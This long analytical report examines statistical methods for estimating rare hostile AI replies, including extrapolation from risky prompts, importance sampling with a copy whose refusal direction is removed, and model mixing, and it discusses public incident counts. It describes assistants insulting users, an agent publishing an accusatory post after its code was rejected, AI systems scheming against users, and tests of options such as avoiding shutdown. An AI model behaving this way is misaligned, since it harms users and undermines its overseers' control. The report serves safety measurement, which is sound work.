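If an assistant's true rate were one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would report about 10 hostile replies per 100,000, roughly a hundred times too many. OpenAI forecast a similar rate, 8.6 per 100,000, for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol. That forecast is compatible with a model that almost never produces harassment, but also with one that regularly does and a judge that makes few mistakes. It does limit how often the judge wrongly flags replies in that traffic, because that rate, f, can't be much larger than the total flag rate.

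A researcher who knew f could subtract the expected false flags from the total, but would need a very large sample because the number of false flags varies by chance. In N replies, that number has a standard deviation of about √(N × f), while the hostile replies add only N × p. For the hostile replies to exceed twice the standard deviation, N must be at least 4f/p², which is 400 million replies in the example. The researcher would also need to know f with an error well below 1%, because a 1% error in f is as large as p.

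Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M analysis, 35% of the messages that both the moderation software and the list of hostile phrases flagged were aimed at the assistant, compared with 8.1% of those that only the software flagged. Most of the remaining errors were erotica and role-play full of swearing, which both methods mistook for hostility.

Having people read the flagged replies is more practical. The 10,100 flags in the example would take about 170 hours at a minute each, which is modest work for a large company. But reading flags doesn't reveal the hostile replies that the judge missed. In the same analysis, one researcher read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found mistreatment of the assistant in four. For hostile replies, s is even harder to measure, because a company needs a good number of real examples to test the judge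 on, and few are known.

### How far the counts are from the known cases

If the judge caught every hostile reply, the combined harassment and hate rates would put an upper limit on p of about one in 1,000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The real rate is probably far lower, since most users never seem to receive an insult. But the study's floor is one in 200,000, and no published count goes lower. At two billion replies a day, a rate at that floor would still mean 10,000 hostile replies daily.

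The three well-documented cases could therefore have come from assistants with very different rates of abusive replies. They also involved Google's and Tencent's models, whereas the deployment simulation figures are all for OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues don't know whether WildChat predicts the behavior of other companies' models as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's, so they encourage those companies to make the same comparison between public conversations and their own traffic.

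A direct count of abusive replies at Google or Tencent would need a definition limited to abuse of the user, people to read the flagged replies, and a much larger sample than OpenAI's.

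## Can a rate too low to see in testing be estimated?

It takes an enormous sample to tell an insult rate of one in ten million from one in ten trillion by counting replies. But anyone who has a language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate the probability of a particular reply directly, even if that reply would never turn up in sampling.

The probability of one exact wording can be calculated directly, but the rate of hostile replies is a sum over every possible insult in every conversation, which is far too many to calculate one by one. Researchers have developed shortcuts. Some extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test set to riskier ones outside it. Others sample from a deliberately worsened copy of the model and correct for the difference. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for insults in ordinary chats, so the evidence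 comes from other kinds of bad output.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Most tests record only whether each prompt produced a bad output, so a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries usually gets the same result as one that fails once in a trillion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed instead recording each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a bad output.

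The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Larger sets of prompts tend to contain riskier ones, and the researchers found that the riskiest prompt gets riskier at a predictable pace. They first convert each elicitation probability e into a score:

ψ = −log(−log e)

The score rises with e. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for one in 100 and 0.4 for one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of this share lies close to a straight line:

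log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. In a set of n prompts, the riskiest one should have a score that about one prompt in n reaches. Setting S equal to 1/n gives that score:

ψ_max(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then insert the much larger n of a deployment. Converting the score back into a probability gives

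−log e_max(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad output (10^−9) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, so the forecast is 4 at 10,000 prompts, 2.7 at 100,000 and 1.8 at a million. At that rate, a million prompts will include one that gives a bad output about once in 60 tries, although no prompt in the test had more than a one-in-a-million chance.

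### How good the forecasts were

Anthropic's main experiment covered instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers calculated how likely each of four Claude models was to answer with one fixed sentence containing the instructions. They then fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the highest probability across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

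The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average.

For hostile replies, the more useful quantity is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces a bad output when each gets a single reply. With e_i for the elicitation probability of prompt i, this chance is

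1 − (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n)

The researchers used a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one such reply across up to 500,000 prompts. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. The chance was sometimes high even when no individual prompt was risky, as it would be for an assistant with a tiny risk in every conversation.

A computer can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass, but real instructions, like real insults, can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or more answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but the researchers say repeated sampling takes much more computation.

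In one experiment that did not involve users trying to get harmful answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. It also wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by only 0.05 on average. But the average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

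The researchers acknowledge that their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests, because checking at the scale of billions would cost too much. They also note that the line depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set could give a different forecast. The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. They suggest that developers could meet this condition by drawing test prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, but note that users may start doing new things with a model.

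### A rare kind of conversation

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically how the forecast can go wrong. One error is a tendency to overestimate risk, which comes from fitting a line to ten randomly scattered scores and appears even when the true scores follow a straight line. They calculate that a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test gives, on average, the risk for a deployment about 4.6 times larger than that. At 1,000 times the size of the test, the factor is about 9.6. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so a company that relied on them would usually err on the side of caution.

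The error in the other direction matters more for hostile replies. Suppose that a small share ε of prompts belongs to a distinct, dangerous kind. A test of m prompts may contain none of them, while a deployment of N prompts contains some. The chance of this is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one conversation in a million is of the dangerous kind, an assistant answering two billion messages a day would encounter it about 2,000 times a day. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss it 99.9% of the time, and a test of a million would still miss it 37% of the time. If the test missed it, the line would describe only ordinary conversations, and the forecast would be too low. Fitting the line to the dangerous kind would take far more than ten such conversations, which means testing far more than ten million in total.

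The Michigan student's last prompt, which contained run-together answers and stray labels from an online quiz, may have been a conversation of this kind. If so, a test set of ordinary homework questions would have contained nothing like it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures become easier to forecast. They gave the small open model Qwen3-0.6B a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and measured the probability that its next token would be the password. About 0.3% of the prompts came from an automated search for text that would extract it. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not been trained with, and it made leaks far less likely. In a limited trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, the error fell only 1.4-fold. The training data also included the dangerous kind of prompt, so a developer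 has to know of a weakness before training against it. Schwarzer and Niekum call the experiments a proof of concept and say that applying the method to naturally occurring rare failures remains an open problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum also measured something closer to rude replies. They took 121,097 opening messages from WildChat that a moderation classifier had flagged and calculated the probability that Qwen3-0.6B would begin its reply with one of 38 tokens from a list of obscene words. Their forecasts for 50,000 messages, made from samples of 5,000, were only slightly too high on average, and this average error was the smallest among the five quantities they tried. However, they used only opening messages that the classifier had flagged, and an obscene first word is a poor measure of hostility. Gemini's message to the student, for example, opened by addressing him as "human", which a list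 of obscene words would not include.

### Sampling from a worse model

A different approach estimates the risk of one conversation at a time. Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model that produces bad outputs often, sample from the copy, and reduce the weight of each bad output according to how much likelier the copy made it. This is importance sampling, an established way of studying rare events. Let y_1 to y_k be k replies drawn from the worsened copy in conversation c, and let h(y) be 1 if a judge model labels a reply bad and 0 if not. The estimate is

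(1/k) × Σ_i h(y_i) × P(y_i | c) / P_worse(y_i | c)

where P is the original model's probability for the reply and P_worse is the copy's. Suppose the original gives a hostile reply once in a million times and the copy gives one half the time. Of 1,000 replies from the copy, about 500 will be hostile. The copy makes hostile replies 500,000 times likelier, so on average each gets a weight of two in a million. The 500 weights add up to one in 1,000, and dividing by the 1,000 replies gives the right answer, one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of replies for the same estimate.

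In practice the weights vary, because each is a product of ratios over all the tokens in a reply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at every token, the ratio reaches about 7 after 200 tokens. If they differ by 5%, it reaches about 17,000. A few replies with huge weights can then determine most of the estimate, so the copy should differ from the original as little as possible while still producing bad outputs.

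To make the copy, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They took the average difference as a direction associated with refusing and partly removed it while the model was running. They could also blend the copy's probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the first few tokens before the original took over. Tokens written after the switch don't affect the weight, because they come from the original model. Switching this way suits abuse that depends on an unlikely opening, after which the original model would continue in the same tone. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

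The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would contain no bad output 95% of the time. The ordinary estimates are themselves uncertain, because even at a true rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 samples contain only about ten bad outputs, enough to fix the rate to within a factor of about two. Estimates far below one in 10,000 have not been checked directly.

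Angell and colleagues also tried the method where users had not asked for anything harmful. They gave two open models 20 questions likely to draw out flattery and 20 likely to draw out invented facts, such as one about the mating habits of a fictitious octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger where bad answers were rarer. In much the same way, a researcher could make a copy of a model that tends to insult people, by collecting hostile and polite replies and finding how the model's activity differs between them. The copy that stops refusing would be of little use, because a model that agrees to harmful requests doesn't necessarily insult people who ask for help with homework.

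### What the worsened copy can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum object that the altered distribution has to cover every region where failures occur, and that building it generally requires the knowledge the researcher is looking for. Suppose the copy mostly swears at people, while the original's rare hostile replies are mostly cold, contemptuous essays. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy might contain no such essays, and the estimate would then cover only the swearing. The formula is still correct on average, because an occasional sample would include an essay with an enormous weight. But a researcher with one such sample of 1,000 would see a low, steady number and no sign of a problem.

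Mistakes by the judge cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In the example with 1,000 replies, about 500 were polite, and the original model produces polite replies about twice as often as the copy does. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps from one in a million to about one in 500. The method therefore estimates how often the judge would flag the original's replies, which can be far above the rate of hostile replies. Correcting these mistakes takes less work than in a direct count, though, because the flagged replies with the largest weights account for most of the estimate and a person could read those first.

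Angell and colleagues say that judges are fallible and could miss harm from a capable enough misaligned model. They also say their method needs access to the model's weights. They chose prompts with a fair chance of failure because they had to check their estimates by ordinary sampling, and a typical harmless prompt almost never produces a failure. They left reasoning models for later work, but give a formula for them in which the weight covers the hidden draft and the judge reads only the answer.

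They also used their estimates to forecast risk on new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts is riskier than τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They randomly split their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using 30% for testing and 70% to stand in for deployment, and the forecasts matched the outcomes well. This was an easy test, because each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every deployment prompt had a close variant in the test set. The formula also doesn't extrapolate beyond the risks measured in testing, so it can't predict a prompt riskier than the riskiest one tested.

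### Extrapolating between two models

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, published a method that also uses a less safe copy but needs no weights for the individual replies. At every token they mix the scores of the two models:

z_α = α × z_original + (1 − α) × z_less safe

At α = 0 the mixture behaves like the unsafe copy, and at α = 1 like the original. The method measures the mixture's rate of harmful answers at values of α where they are fairly common, then extrapolates to α = 1. The extrapolation works because, in tests, the logarithm of the rate fell in roughly a straight line as α rose, once the rate was below one half. If the mixture gave harmful answers 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 3.2% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.8, extending the line would give a rate of 0.1% for the original model.

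They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 200 harmful requests from a standard collection, with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They looked only at requests the model had never complied with in 100 tries, and measured how well each method separated those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies.

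The figure of 30 measures how well the method sorts prompts, not how close its estimated rates were to the true ones. Sorting may be enough for deciding which prompts need attention. Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method beat importance sampling, but the version they tested drew replies from the fully altered copy, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues had found useful. No one has fairly compared the two improved methods.

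Pernice and Aranguri name two limits of their method. It needs a second model in which the failure is common, and it relies on a straight-line pattern that they observed but that may not hold elsewhere. For hostile replies, a company could use a version of the assistant from before its politeness training, or train a hostile one. But nobody has shown that the rate of insults falls in a straight line between a rude model and a polite one. If the line bent sharply near α = 1, the estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and the company could check it only with the enormous sample it was trying to avoid.

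### Searching over the inputs

All of these methods start with a list of prompts. Another approach starts with a description of all possible inputs and estimates how likely a random one is to cause a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this as a general problem and tested solutions on very small models with one, two or four layers. They set the temperature to zero, so each input had a fixed output, and estimated the chance that a random input would make one chosen token the most likely next token.

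The inputs came from eight simple recipes, such as random English words or "He screamed" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They kept target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

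Their importance sampling chose input tokens that raised the target token's score more often, then corrected for this bias. They contrasted it with methods that need no example of the failure. One of these splits the model's internal state just before the output into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce an output that no real run did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be.

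Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be as hard as the original problem. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in the other approach. A developer might use it in training to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without finding a prompt that causes it.

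The homework case is difficult because nobody can write a formula for what users type, and a string of random words is nothing like a pasted quiz. Later work on large models has mostly replaced the formula with collections of real or machine-written prompts. Angell and colleagues say their estimates for single prompts could be combined with methods like Wu and Hilton's, which estimate over many prompts.

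*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Dorman and colleagues, works with the model's outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, the method needs no altered copy of the model. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step from one sample to another, to draw text from a distribution shifted by a judge's score towards the rare behaviour. The experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

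Readability changes gradually, so each step of this kind of search can improve the score a little. A judge that only labels replies as hostile or not gives no such guidance, because almost every small change to a helpful answer about household incomes produces another helpful answer that also scores zero. A researcher would probably need a judge that scores degrees of coldness or irritation, and would have to hope that the known insults lie at the end of that scale.

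### Foreseeing the reply to a homework question

Google might have been able to estimate the risk of a hostile reply to the student with importance sampling or the mixing method, if it had started with his exact conversation and a copy of Gemini that tended to insult people. But before the reply, nobody had any reason to choose that conversation from billions. A company would have to start with a random sample of its traffic.

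The estimate depends on how the risk is spread across conversations. Suppose the company draws 1,000 conversations at random, has a hostile copy answer each one once, and weights the hostile replies. If every conversation carries a one-in-100-million risk, about half of the copy's replies will be hostile, with an average weight of two in 100 million, and the estimate will be close to one in 100 million. If instead one conversation in 100 million always turns hostile and the others never do, the sample will almost certainly contain only the others. Every hostile reply will then have a weight of zero, so the estimate will be zero. The company would need about 300 million conversations for a 95% chance of including a dangerous one.

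So importance sampling could estimate the risk of a hostile reply caused by unlucky sampling, but not one caused by an isolated trigger. Anthropic's extrapolation could help in the cases between them, if the risk rises gradually as conversations become stranger. Perhaps a gloomy subject, a long series of questions and some stray formatting each made Gemini a little more likely to turn hostile. A large enough test would contain many conversations with one or two of these features, and extrapolating from the riskiest of them might predict the risk of the conversation that had all three. Extrapolation would not predict the abuse if a single stray space caused it.

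The published tests are a long way from either situation, as the table shows.

| Method | Models tested | Inputs | What the tester must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts (Anthropic) | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Requests for dangerous instructions; invented system prompts | A target output, and prompts like those in deployment |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Small open models | Harmful requests; leading questions | A judge, and a copy that often fails in the same way |
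| Mixing two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Qwen 3 4B | Harmful requests | A judge, and a second model that often fails |
| Estimating over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Models with one to four layers | Random strings of tokens | A target token, and a formula for the inputs |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (Dorman and colleagues) | A model trained on children's stories | Not a test of chat prompts | A judge that gives a graded score |

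Every method requires someone to specify the failure first. This is a small obstacle for plain insults, since companies already test for harassment, but a larger one for less obvious forms. A judge that reads only text would have missed the obscenity that Yuanbao drew into a New Year picture, and a judge looking for abuse of the user would probably have missed Gemini calling itself a disgrace 86 times. The judge's instructions would have had to mention each possibility.

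The length of the known conversations is easier to deal with. The published experiments mostly used single messages, and simulating a user over several turns adds its own errors. A company can avoid those errors by taking real conversations from its logs, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations, and estimating the risk of the next reply only. Using real conversations with this kind of estimate would let it study rates below one in 200,000, the lowest rate that OpenAI's counts can detect. Outsiders could do the same with public conversations, but only for models whose weights are public, which excludes Gemini.

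Instead of using a test set, a company could also monitor the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, which Anthropic's researchers suggest as a measure of how close it has come to an unwanted output. An assistant already calculates the probability of every possible next token, so the software could add up the probabilities of known abusive openings at the start of each reply and record the total. This would cover all conversations, including those no tester would have thought of, and would show near misses even when the user received a polite answer. But it would catch only the openings on the list, so it would miss insults that begin with an innocent word or come halfway through a reply.

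The methods are easiest to apply after an incident, when the conversation is known. For a chat with a one-in-1,000 chance of abuse, a 10- to 20-fold saving would replace about 3,000 ordinary reruns with a few hundred replies from a suitable copy of the model. The result would be an estimated probability of abuse instead of a yes or no.

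## Which hostile replies become public, and what can be inferred from them?

Only a company can search its own logs or run its own model's weights. Everyone else learns about hostile replies from the few that users publish. These replies may not be typical, and their number depends on users and journalists as well as on the assistant.

### From a reply to a headline

Before a hostile reply can become widely known, the user has to notice it, save it and post it publicly. Other people then have to believe the post and share it, and a journalist has to write about it. Each step has a probability, conditional on the steps before it. The product of these probabilities is the publicity rate q, the share of hostile replies that become widely known.

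Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the table uses invented values. It assumes an assistant that sends two billion replies a day with a per-reply rate p of one in 100 million, which gives about 7,300 hostile replies a year.

| Step | Chance of passing it | Hostile replies left |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the hostility | 80% | 5,840 |
| The user saves the reply | 25% | 1,460 |
| The user posts it publicly | 20% | 292 |
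| Other people believe the post | 50% | 146 |
| They share it widely | 10% | 15 |
| The press reports it | 50% | 7 |

With these numbers q is one in 1,000, and the public sees about seven cases a year. In general,

expected public cases = N × p × q

If hostile replies become public independently of one another, the yearly number of public cases follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is 7.3 cases a year, about 96% of years would have between 3 and 13, even if neither the assistant nor the press changed.

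In practice q probably changes. A first case makes later posts more believable and gives journalists an earlier story to connect them to. TechNode, for example, mentioned January's insults in its report on Yuanbao's New Year greeting. If q rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the same assistant's public cases would rise from about seven a year to about 36.

Chance also affects every step. If Vidhay Reddy's sister had not been sitting next to him, Gemini's message might never have become public.

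### What a count of public cases can tell us

The number of public cases is an estimate of Npq. Where N is roughly known, dividing by it gives an estimate of pq, but not of p or q separately. Each assistant in this table sends two billion replies a day, and all have the same expected number of public cases.

| Per-reply rate p | Publicity rate q | Hostile replies per year | Public cases per year |
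|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 7.3 million | 7.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 730,000 | 7.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 7,300 | 7.3 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 73 | 7.3 |

A newspaper reader could not tell these assistants apart. However, q is at most 1, so p is at least pq.

When there has been only one public case, even the product pq is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the expected number of public cases runs from about 0.025 to 5.57, a factor of 220. At the lower end, the chance of seeing one or more cases is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of seeing one or none is also 2.5%. If q is one in 1,000, one public case in 730 billion replies is compatible with a p anywhere from one in 29 billion to one in 130 million. If q could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the range for p widens to between one in 290 billion and one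 in 1.3 million.

Even the lower end of the interval is too high if the case is the reason we are looking at that assistant. If 100 assistants each average 0.01 public cases a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a case in a given year, and the one that does will make the news. The interval for that assistant would start at 0.025, above the true value of 0.01.

The choice of period can mislead in the same way. If Yuanbao sends 150 million replies a day (an invented figure), it sent about 6.75 billion in the 45 days between its two documented insults. That would put pq at about one in 3.4 billion, but a period that starts and ends with an insult exaggerates the rate. If those were the only public cases in a whole year, the same traffic would put pq at about one in 27 billion.

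### The worst of many draws

People are more likely to post and share a death threat than a curt remark, so q depends on how severe the reply is. Suppose that 99% of an assistant's 7,300 yearly hostile replies are curt and 1% are threats. If a curt reply has a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming widely known and a threat has a one-in-100 chance, then on average 0.07 curt replies and 0.73 threats would become widely known each year. About nine in ten of the public cases would be threats, even though threats make up only 1% of hostile replies.

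The worst reply also tends to get worse as an assistant's traffic grows, even if the model stays the same. Suppose we score severity on a scale where hostile replies become ten times rarer with each extra point. Half of them would score below 0.3. With 7,300 hostile replies a year, the worst would typically score about 3.9. With ten times the traffic, there would be 73,000 and the worst would score about 4.9. The median would still be 0.3, but someone who saw only the replies in the news could wrongly conclude that the assistant had become crueller.

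How much worse the worst reply gets with each tenfold growth in traffic depends on how quickly replies become rarer as severity rises, which nobody has measured. Severity may also have a ceiling, since a coherent message telling the user to die may be close to the worst that text can do. If so, above a certain volume, more traffic would bring more such messages but no worse ones.

Severity alone can't explain which hostile replies become public, because Yuanbao's "get lost" was a mild insult and still became international news. It probably drew more attention because it sounded like an irritated colleague answering a routine coding request, and because there was already a rumour that Tencent's staff were writing the replies. Even an ordinary insult can be newsworthy if an assistant isn't supposed to be able to write it.

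Public cases are a poor guide to hostile replies in general. Most hostile replies could be sarcastic remarks that users forget after closing the chat, and a company that tested only for death threats might miss them.

### What people click on and share

Research on news gives some idea of what happens after a reply is posted. In *What Makes Online Content Viral*, Berger and Milkman (2012) followed all 6,956 articles on the New York Times home page over three months in 2008. A program checked the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles every 15 minutes, and 20% of the articles reached it. Software measured how positive or negative the wording of each article was, and readers rated 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked.

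After controlling for an article's place on the home page, its length, its author's fame and other factors, Berger and Milkman estimated that an article one standard deviation angrier than average was 34% more likely to reach the list. The figures were 30% for awe, 21% for anxiety and 14% for surprise, while sadness lowered the chance by 16%. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall. They argue that people share what stirs them up, whether the feeling is pleasant or not.

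One of their experiments used a customer complaint. Each of 45 people read one of two versions of a story about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. In the angrier version, headed "United Smashes Guitars", the airline refused to pay. In the milder one, it was willing to help with the cost. On a seven-point scale, people rated their likelihood of sharing the angrier story at 5.71 on average, against 3.37 for the milder one. A hostile reply to a harmless request is a similar story, in which a company's product treats a customer badly, and it is also surprising.

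Anger does not seem to have the same effect on what people read. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments in which Upworthy, a website known for click-bait, had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same story. People had seen the 53,699 headlines 205 million times and clicked on them 2.8 million times. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Words associated with sadness raised clicks slightly, those associated with fear lowered them, and those associated with anger had no clear effect.

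Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger matters more for sharing than for reading because sharing is public and reading is private. The two studies also measured different things, since Berger and Milkman had people judge whole articles and the Upworthy analysis counted words in headlines. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study of headline experiments, describes a wider disagreement. People post more about happy things than unhappy things on Twitter, but bad events attract more attention and are remembered longer.

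These effects are small compared with the uncertainty about q, the publicity rate, which could be anywhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000. Even a 34% advantage from anger is small next to that thousandfold range. The average click rate on Upworthy was 1.39%, so one negative word added about one click for every 3,100 people who saw the headline. Both studies also compared news stories that editors had already chosen to publish, so they apply only to the last steps in the chain. Whether an insulted user takes a screenshot or closes the window probably matters much more, and no study seems to have measured that.

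### Counts built from users' posts

Some researchers have turned users' posts into datasets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied Replika, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. They downloaded six years of posts from its largest Reddit forum, up to March 2023, and used software to read the text in the screenshots, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers sorted 2,000 of the excerpts by hand, and the language model GPT-4o sorted the rest.

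They found harmful behaviour by Replika in 10,371 excerpts (29.3%). The largest category, harassment and violence, made up 34.3% of the harmful cases and included unwanted sexual advances. Verbal abuse made up 6.4% (658 cases). In one, a user asked Replika what it had learned about them and it answered "You're a failure", which fits the definition of a hostile reply. Not all 658 cases would fit it, because the category also includes abuse of other people.

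The 29.3% is the share of posted exchanges that were harmful, which can be much higher than the share of all exchanges with Replika. If only 1% of all exchanges were harmful, users who were 41 times as likely to post a harmful exchange as a harmless one would still produce the same 29.3%. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, they would have to be about 410 times as likely. Neither ratio is implausible, because people rarely post dull conversations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post on the forum may not represent other users.

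Users also invited some of the harm. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. GPT-4o may also have inflated the total, because the human coders found harm in only 22.7% of their 2,000 excerpts. Those excerpts were a random sample, so chance would explain a difference of about one or two percentage points, but the difference was nearly seven.

The study does show that Replika, a companion chatbot, insulted people in many different ways, and it gives examples that a company could use to test a judge model. It provides less evidence about general assistants such as Gemini, because Replika was meant to imitate a relationship, and quarrels are part of how people write about relationships.

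For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for another kind of misbehaviour, in which AI systems act against their users' wishes or hide what they are doing. They collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a sign of trouble and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

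The researchers were not looking for insults, but the highest-scoring incident involved hostility. A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The volunteer was not the agent's user and had not asked it for anything, so the post was not a hostile reply.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject does not seem to explain the whole rise. But the expected count is Npq, and all three factors could have changed. If the use of AI agents had tripled and users had become 63% more likely to post clear evidence, the count would have risen 4.9-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations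 because they don't know how many interactions went well.

Eastern Eye (2026) reported that a later count by the same centre had passed 1,600 incidents for 2026. Most came from software developers, who are probably over-represented on X, habitually take screenshots and have an audience that understands them. Someone planning a funeral or a holiday with an assistant is less likely to post the result there.

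About a fifth of the 895 posts repeated an incident that the researchers had already counted, and reports of hostile replies need merging for the same reason. Yuanbao's insults to the coding user appear in newspapers, in the AI Incident Database and in the OECD's incident monitor, under the title *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026). These reports all seem to go back to one user's post and Tencent's response to it, so they are not independent confirmations.

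Catalogues that rely on news reports have a further bias, since journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional and about a person. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of their incidents, many of which were technical. But such catalogues probably contain too many hostile replies relative to duller failures, because a death wish sent to a student is the kind of story journalists report.

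### Staged posts and silent users

A count of posts can be too high because some are false. A user can edit a picture, change the text of a web page in their browser before taking a screenshot, or trick an assistant into repeating an abusive sentence. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it shows only the last exchange, because the user may have requested the abuse by telling the assistant earlier to play a bully or by saving a standing instruction to be rude.

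Fakes can outnumber genuine cases even if very few people make them. In the invented example, users post 292 genuine hostile replies a year. If one in a million of an assistant's 1.2 billion users staged a fake in the same year, there would be 1,200 fakes, and about 80% of the posts would be fake. The same problem arises when a judge model searches for a very rare kind of reply. A single unverified screenshot from an unknown account is therefore weak evidence, however realistic it looks.

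Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their judge to mark down jokes, promotional posts and cases with unclear context. Such rules also remove genuine cases that are badly documented. Counting only verified cases therefore underestimates the number of genuine cases, while counting every claim may overestimate it.

Most of the missing cases probably never reach the internet. Some users don't care, some complain only to the company, and some use the assistant at work and can't publish the conversation. Others delete their posts, as the coding user did. A search restricted to X would have missed the original posts in both that case, on RedNote, and the Gemini case, on Reddit.

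All three well-documented cases came from conversations a person could comfortably show to strangers, about homework, computer code and a greeting card. Someone insulted while discussing a divorce or an illness would have to publish the private part too, or post a cropped picture that people might not believe. Hostile replies in personal conversations are therefore probably less likely to become public. Assistants may also be most likely to behave strangely in these conversations, since emotional subjects moved the model furthest from its usual character in the experiments on Qwen 3. If so, the known cases are misleading about where the risk is highest.

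### What links and logs can prove

The evidence for a case can show that the exchange took place, but other questions often stay open.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Somebody has a picture of the text | Whether the assistant wrote it, and what came before |
| Screen recording | The text appeared on a screen | Whether the user had altered the page or given earlier instructions |
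| Link to the chat on the company's site | The company's server holds this conversation | Hidden instructions, uploaded files and the exact model version |
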